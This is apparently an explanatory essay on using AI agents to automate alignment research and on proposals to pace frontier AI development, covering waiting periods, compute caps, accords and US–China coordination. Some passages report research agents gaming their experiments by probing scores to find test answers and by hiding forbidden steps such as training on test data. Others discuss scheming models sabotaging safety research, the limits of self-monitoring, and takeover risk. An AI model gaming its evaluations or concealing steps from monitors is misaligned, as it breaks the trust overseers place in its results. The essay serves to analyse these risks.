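Anthropic then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5's version had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This was a small-scale test of the plan to have weaker models align stronger ones, and it went far better than the attempt on Sonnet 4 in the spring. But it covered only the ten problems the agents were working on, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning.

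### Why capability work is easier to check

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, where success is easy to verify, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is. They consider capability research mostly crisp, because a researcher can change how a model is trained, measure whether it solves more problems and try again. A safety researcher wants to know whether a model will do something terrible once it is in use, but can't safely find out by letting it try. She has to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much they reveal about what the model will do.

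If automation favours clearly defined work, it will favour capabilities. The Anthropic experiments are a useful check on this argument because they cover safety problems with good metrics. The agents did very well, which shows that AI can automate safety research when it has a measurable goal. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because progress on them could be measured, and Anthropic says most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat as the one it used in April.

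Capability research also has fuzzy parts, such as deciding which of a hundred promising ideas deserves a large training run. Agents can also do poorly on capability tasks that have a clear score. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes a test from March in which agents had ten hours to post-train small language models. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for human teams. Models have improved a lot since then, but at the time agents did worse than people on this task and, using the same model, far better than people on a clearly scored safety task.

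So both fields include some work that suits AI and some that doesn't, but they differ in what happens after a mistake. A company that backs the wrong capability idea gets a disappointing model and loses money, but it finds out that it was wrong. A company that wrongly concludes a model is safe may find out through a disaster. Capability researchers can wait and use the next large training run to settle many fuzzy questions, but safety researchers often can't.

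Anthropic is more hopeful about judgment. It argues that most AI progress comes from many small improvements rather than flashes of insight, and that agents may make up for poor taste by trying a huge number of ideas. This approach worked in April, but only because the agents could find out which ideas succeeded. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas to designing good tests. This seems right, and designing a test for something like hidden dishonesty is itself a fuzzy task.

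One possible way around this is for agents to find a general method for training strong models with weak supervision. People could then use it to train AI on fuzzy research tasks that they can't grade well themselves. Another approach is to break a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues consider both promising but unsolved. In the second approach, some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgment, and nobody has a good method for combining the answers.

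### Can people trust the results?

A model that secretly pursued its own goals could sabotage the research that would expose it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even a model without such goals could mislead people. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI also makes mistakes that no human would, which reviewers may not think to look for. Because many copies of one model do the work, they may all make the same mistake.

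An invented example shows why shared mistakes matter so much. Suppose a company starts out thinking that its new model is as likely as not to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a hidden goal. Ten AI-written papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{10}} \approx 0.1\%$$

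Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results mean nothing. The chance of scheming is then

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 5\%$$

or about 50 times as high, even though none of the ten papers contains an error of its own. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change this figure.

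Some of the agents also cheated in the experiments. In April one agent worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing its own answers one at a time and watching the score. Another noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block the tricks, the agents found new ones.

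In the August study, a monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records, or 2.4%. In some, the agent tried to hide a forbidden step, such as training on test data. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so it may have missed anything the research agents couldn't recognize as wrong. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

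Agents don't always cheat. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of results in their two projects, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the experiments didn't support them. Researchers can also make cheating harder. Chen and colleagues kept one test completely hidden and had the agents describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results, so nobody could rewrite the explanation afterwards.

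These precautions work best when there is a hidden test to compare against. For fuzzy research, a person has to read the argument and decide whether it is sound, which is slow. Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck there. If agents produce safety research faster than people can check it, the company has to wait, trust other AI systems to check it, or go ahead without knowing whether it is sound.

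### When capabilities speed up by five and safety by three

Suppose 100 safety researchers have five years before dangerous systems arrive, and each does one unit of work a year, for a total of 500. AI then makes capability research five times as fast and safety research three times as fast. If capability progress speeds up by the same factor as the research, the safety window shrinks to one year, and the work done in it is

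$$500 \times \frac{3}{5} = 300$$

Each researcher gets three times as much done per year, but the field finishes 40% less work before the deadline. To avoid losing ground, AI must speed up safety research at least as much as it speeds up capabilities.

| Capability progress | Safety research | Safety window | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 5 years | 500 |
| 5 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 1 year | 300 |
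| 5 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 1 year | 500 |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 2.5 years | 750 |

The last row could be the realistic one. Capability research also needs scarce chips, so doing it five times as fast may only double the pace of progress, while safety experiments on small models need far fewer chips. If so, automation would help safety even with the smaller multiplier.

An average multiplier of three can also hide a serious gap. Suppose half of the necessary safety work is crisp and AI makes it five times as fast, while the other half is fuzzy and doesn't speed up. In the one-year window, the 50 people on crisp problems do 250 units, as much as they would have done in five years without AI. The 50 on fuzzy problems do only 50 of the 250 units needed. The missing work all requires judgment, and more progress on the crisp half can't replace it.

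Wen and colleagues hope that handing well-defined problems to AI will free people for the vaguer ones. If all 100 researchers moved to the fuzzy half and the agents needed no supervision, they would do 100 units in the year, which is twice as much but still less than half of what is needed. Finishing would take them two and a half years. Carlsmith, who strongly supports automating alignment research, argues that the amount of time available still matters even if AI does most or all of the work.

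## How much time would slowing down buy, and what would it be used for?

In the second half of 2026, the heads of frontier AI companies began to ask for more time themselves. The measures they have proposed or adopted would probably provide between a few days and a few months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make AI much safer. Some of his critics think making AI safe will take many years and therefore requires a deal between the United States and China.

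### From an open letter to draft rules

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including Sutskever's, according to the blogger Willison (2026).

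The signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down later. In 2023, by contrast, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt, and NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'* lists Musk among the backers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, shaken by the break-in, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

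On September 12, in the first of his two essays on pacing, Amodei wrote that companies had to slow down now. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In the first step of his three-step plan, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

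Musk replied that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" and linked it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Altman agreed too, but Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes him saying that pacing doesn't mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid.

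President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling journalists at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a live phone call the next day in which he called the fears "a hoax" to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also thinks the risks are overblown. Beijing also objected to Amodei's essay, which said that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

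Two weeks later, Trump brought the companies together for something much milder. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce these promises in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies also didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method.

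The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

Amodei followed up on November 30 with a second essay, which sets out principles for a law. He asks for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and government power to block dangerous models. On its own, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research and delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks.

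### How the tools would work

Embedded evaluators don't slow a company down, but other measures depend on them because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether a company is keeping its promises. Amodei models them on bank supervisors who work inside the bank. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but the blogger thezvi finds that neither has given them the full access of an employee, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Much of the best evidence in METR's published assessment of Anthropic is redacted, which shows the same difficulty.

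Amodei suggests a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help improve future frontier models. The company could still use its previous model for that work during the wait, so it would slow down rather than stop.

Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and building the next one always takes as much work as people could do in 12 months with the first model's help. Suppose also that the company must wait three months before using each new model.

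| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a three-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| Third | Month 18 | Month 19.5 | 1.5 months |
| Fourth | Month 21 | Month 24 | 3 months |
| Fifth | Month 22.5 | Month 27 | 4.5 months |

Each wait delays the company by a month and a half, because it spends three months working at half the speed it could have reached. That adds a quarter to the time between the second and third models but doubles the time between the fourth and fifth. A waiting period therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up research the most. If AI isn't speeding up research much, the wait has hardly any effect, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is coming lose little by accepting one.

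The wait also gives safety researchers a head start, since they could use the new model immediately. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment and security work for this purpose. But the company decides for itself what counts as safety work, which is one reason TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the rule as one that nobody outside the company can check. Earlier disputes over capability spillover showed that honest people can disagree about which work qualifies.

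Another approach is to cap the computing power used for capability research. In early August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that frontier companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, racing companies use half of their computing power for capability research. Even if spillover from the safety work were worth another 5%, as the forecasters assume, the proposal would cut that share to a fifth of its level in Gan's model.

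The forecasters would make companies publish the code and results from the chips set aside for safety research, with a few exceptions, to stop them from disguising capability research as safety research. A company could still use those chips to find a better way to train models, but its rivals could then use the method without paying for the research. The forecasters would start by setting aside about 5% of chips and raise that share once the rule worked. Auditors would also have to watch for tricks, such as paying an outside firm to generate training data and then buying the data back.

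Compared with a waiting period, a percentage cap slows progress more at lower levels of capability and less at higher ones. That is a disadvantage if most of the danger comes late. But chips are easy to count, so a government would find it harder to use a cap than a waiting period against a company it disliked.

Delaying a training run is simpler. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January because it first wanted to protect its models better against theft and improve its alignment work. TechTrenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month. TechTrenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, which is a good reason to believe the delay is real.

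The most demanding tool is to block a model until its developer has shown that it is safe. OpenAI proposed something like this on the same day as Amodei's second essay. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the first test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The measure is hard to fake but incomplete, because reinforcement learning can make an agent much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

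The AI Futures Project would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and would set a limit, such as a 1% chance of an irreversible AI takeover per month. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, independently of one another, the chance of a takeover would reach about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. A monthly limit would therefore have to become stricter the longer a slowdown lasted.

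The US government already has a makeshift way to block models. It had no law written for AI, so in June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for some weeks. A regulator with published criteria would be more predictable, but it would still rely on assessors to judge risks that nobody can yet measure well. This is why the forecasters now prefer to begin with caps on computing power.

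### A few days or a few months

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) runs Amodei's proposals through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The results are medians, each with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
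| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week delay to one training run would make dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The first row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to get around that with a series of updates, each too small to count. The second row assumes that the 14-day wait lasts throughout takeoff, whereas Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

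A six-week delay by Anthropic would matter less than a two-week waiting period because the delay affects a single run, while the waiting period applies again and again as research speeds up. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods and then use them when the run starts.

These figures depend on a model of how AI will speed up its own development, which nobody has seen happen in full. If chips turn out to limit progress more than ideas do, keeping a new AI model out of capability research would delay progress less than estimated, and postponing the use of a large share of a company's chips would delay it more. The estimates are more useful for comparing the measures than for setting a schedule.

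The strongest measure in the table, Amodei's waiting period, would provide five months at most, well short of the year or two he hoped for in September. He would let a regulator lengthen the wait substantially, and the AI Futures Project has suggested nine months. Blocking unsafe models could add more time, but nobody can say how much without knowing how many models would fail.

### What would people do with the time?

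Companies that have slowed down so far have mostly used the time for security and monitoring. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer while it secured the systems its researchers use and monitored more of what its agents did. Anthropic gives similar reasons for its six-week slowdown, along with better alignment work. These are sensible improvements, and engineers can finish some of them in weeks.

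Research needs a longer delay. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so four weeks would be too short for a study like it, while five months would leave time to finish one and act on the results. If each new model needed its own laboratory trial of dangerous biology, neither delay would be long enough, since Anthropic found such trials too slow for its release schedule. None of the measures would help much with the kind of theory that Soares expects to take decades.

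The choice of policy tool also affects how people spend the time. Under a waiting period, capability researchers keep working with the older model, and nobody has to move to safety research. A minimum share of computing power for safety research would at least provide chips for it. A risk limit would reward companies for choosing safer but more expensive designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read, or for preparing for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected. It would do less for long-term alignment research, because a company can keep next month's risk low without that research.

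Amodei wants time for alignment work and for the public to decide how people should use the technology. He thinks companies can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. Lifland replies that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI researchers. He and his colleagues want many years. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate.

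They disagree less about the benefit of a single year than this suggests. In the AI Futures Project example that Gan used, the 75% chance of catastrophe falls to about 40% if American rules slow companies as much as possible while keeping them ahead of China. The forecasters thought such rules could gain a year or so. By their illustrative figures, then, about a year would nearly halve the risk. That fits Amodei's claim in September that the risk would fall greatly, but not his claim in November that it could become very small.

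Lifland has the stronger argument on that second claim for now. Anthropic's head of alignment science has said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so it has little basis for saying that two years would be enough. Thezvi adds that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic decides it can't build AI safely, but that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can or how the company would find out that it couldn't. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgment, and the time needed could shrink quickly if AI agents became good at the open-ended parts of safety research.

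Carlsmith takes a position between the two, writing for himself rather than for Anthropic. He argues that people who oppose any restraint, yet admit that survival might require it, are in effect planning to die if it does. He wants governments to "build the brakes" now so that they can use them if the evidence gets worse. But he also thinks a particular slowdown could do more harm than good even while a serious risk of misalignment remains. He thinks people will need technical safety work however much time they get, so he disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to give it up and campaign for restraint instead.

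The best time to slow down is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits make sense once companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. In August, its forecasters' median dates for reaching that point ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether strong limits would already help. They all wanted a moderate trial immediately, so that companies and auditors could learn how to implement limits.

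### Would other companies catch up?

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes how OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August while Meta pushed ahead. OpenAI says pausing its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

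Sacks tells companies that want government help to slow down if their unreleased models frighten them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that no law forces OpenAI or Anthropic to train larger models. He also says that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the two of them to agree not to build it, but such an agreement could get them into trouble under American antitrust law. According to Lawfare, a company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk, while an agreement between competitors is the central element of a case against them.

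Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models until someone has found a fix. The legal risk of such an agreement depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Amodei wants the government to allow this kind of coordination. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before building confidence in its safety, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Both can be right, because publishing safety standards is much less likely to break the law than agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

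A law that binds every frontier company would remove the legal problem and most of the competitive one. Carlsmith is more hopeful about such laws than about international agreements, though still pessimistic overall. He points out that governments already require detailed proof of safety from airlines and nuclear plants, even though their accidents can't kill everyone.

### Who gains, and who has to wait?

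Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the proposals self-serving and said that talk of danger is useful publicity before a company sells shares. Sacks called the proposals an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep newcomers out. TechTrenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day its delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day.

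The motives may well be mixed, but the effect depends on the rule. Audits and risk reports cost a small company almost as much as a large one, so they favor incumbents unless the law exempts smaller developers. A waiting period instead holds back whoever has the most capable model and lets everyone else catch up, so a market leader that cared only about its lead would have little reason to want one. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law weaken companies' liability for harm or stop states from passing stricter rules, and companies trying to capture a regulator usually ask for both.

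Slowing down would also delay the benefits of AI for everyone else. An essay on the blog Noahpinion warns against taking a slowdown lightly, because AI could bring cures for diseases and abundant robot labour. The issue is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. Suppose someone cares about the next 50 years, expects AI to bring equal benefits in each of them, and sees a 25% chance of a catastrophe that would eliminate all of those benefits. A five-month delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by about 19 points, or three quarters of the total risk. The objection is therefore weak against the measures Amodei proposes and serious against a slowdown of many years. This calculation also averages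 across people, so it doesn't show that a patient who dies during the delay gets nothing from a safer future.

During a slowdown, companies could spread the benefits of existing models. If they had to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers, people might even get more out of today's AI than they would during a race.

### China and the limits of going alone

Trump's main objection is that a slower United States would lose its lead to China. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that American companies were about four to eight months ahead, but it thought China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped entirely, because Chinese companies rely partly on that progress. They copy published methods and train their own models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. If American companies released fewer advances, Chinese companies would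 have less to copy.

Racing may not protect the lead either. American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so a breakthrough model built in California could soon be running in China as well. The forecasters think that slowing AI progress while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead once AI passes human level. This is plausible, but only if companies improve their security in that time.

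Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how long a slowdown can last, and he wants stricter chip export controls to allow a longer one. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included China, because his answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of China and how much from his belief that companies can build AI safely.

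Assuming that China will never slow down could itself prevent a deal. Carlsmith imagines two countries that would each face a 50% risk of extinction if they built superintelligence first and a 60% risk if the other did, but only 10% if neither rushed. A country that expects the other to rush should rush too, but if it expects the other to hold back, rushing would raise its own risk from 10% to 50%. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies, the result depends on what each side expects. Both sides would also have to believe in the danger, and Trump has said that he doesn't believe in it.

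An agreement could buy years or even decades, but the two governments would find it much harder to enforce than a domestic law. Each would have to confirm that the other had no secret data centres and wasn't using declared ones to train new models. Without preparation, both might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time, so the AI Futures Project wants engineers to start building equipment that can verify what a chip is doing. A long agreement would also create an overhang of idle chips, which could make takeoff very fast if the agreement collapsed. Carlsmith, like Belrose, worries more about how much power the enforcers would have.

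Contact between the two governments has so far been modest. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay.
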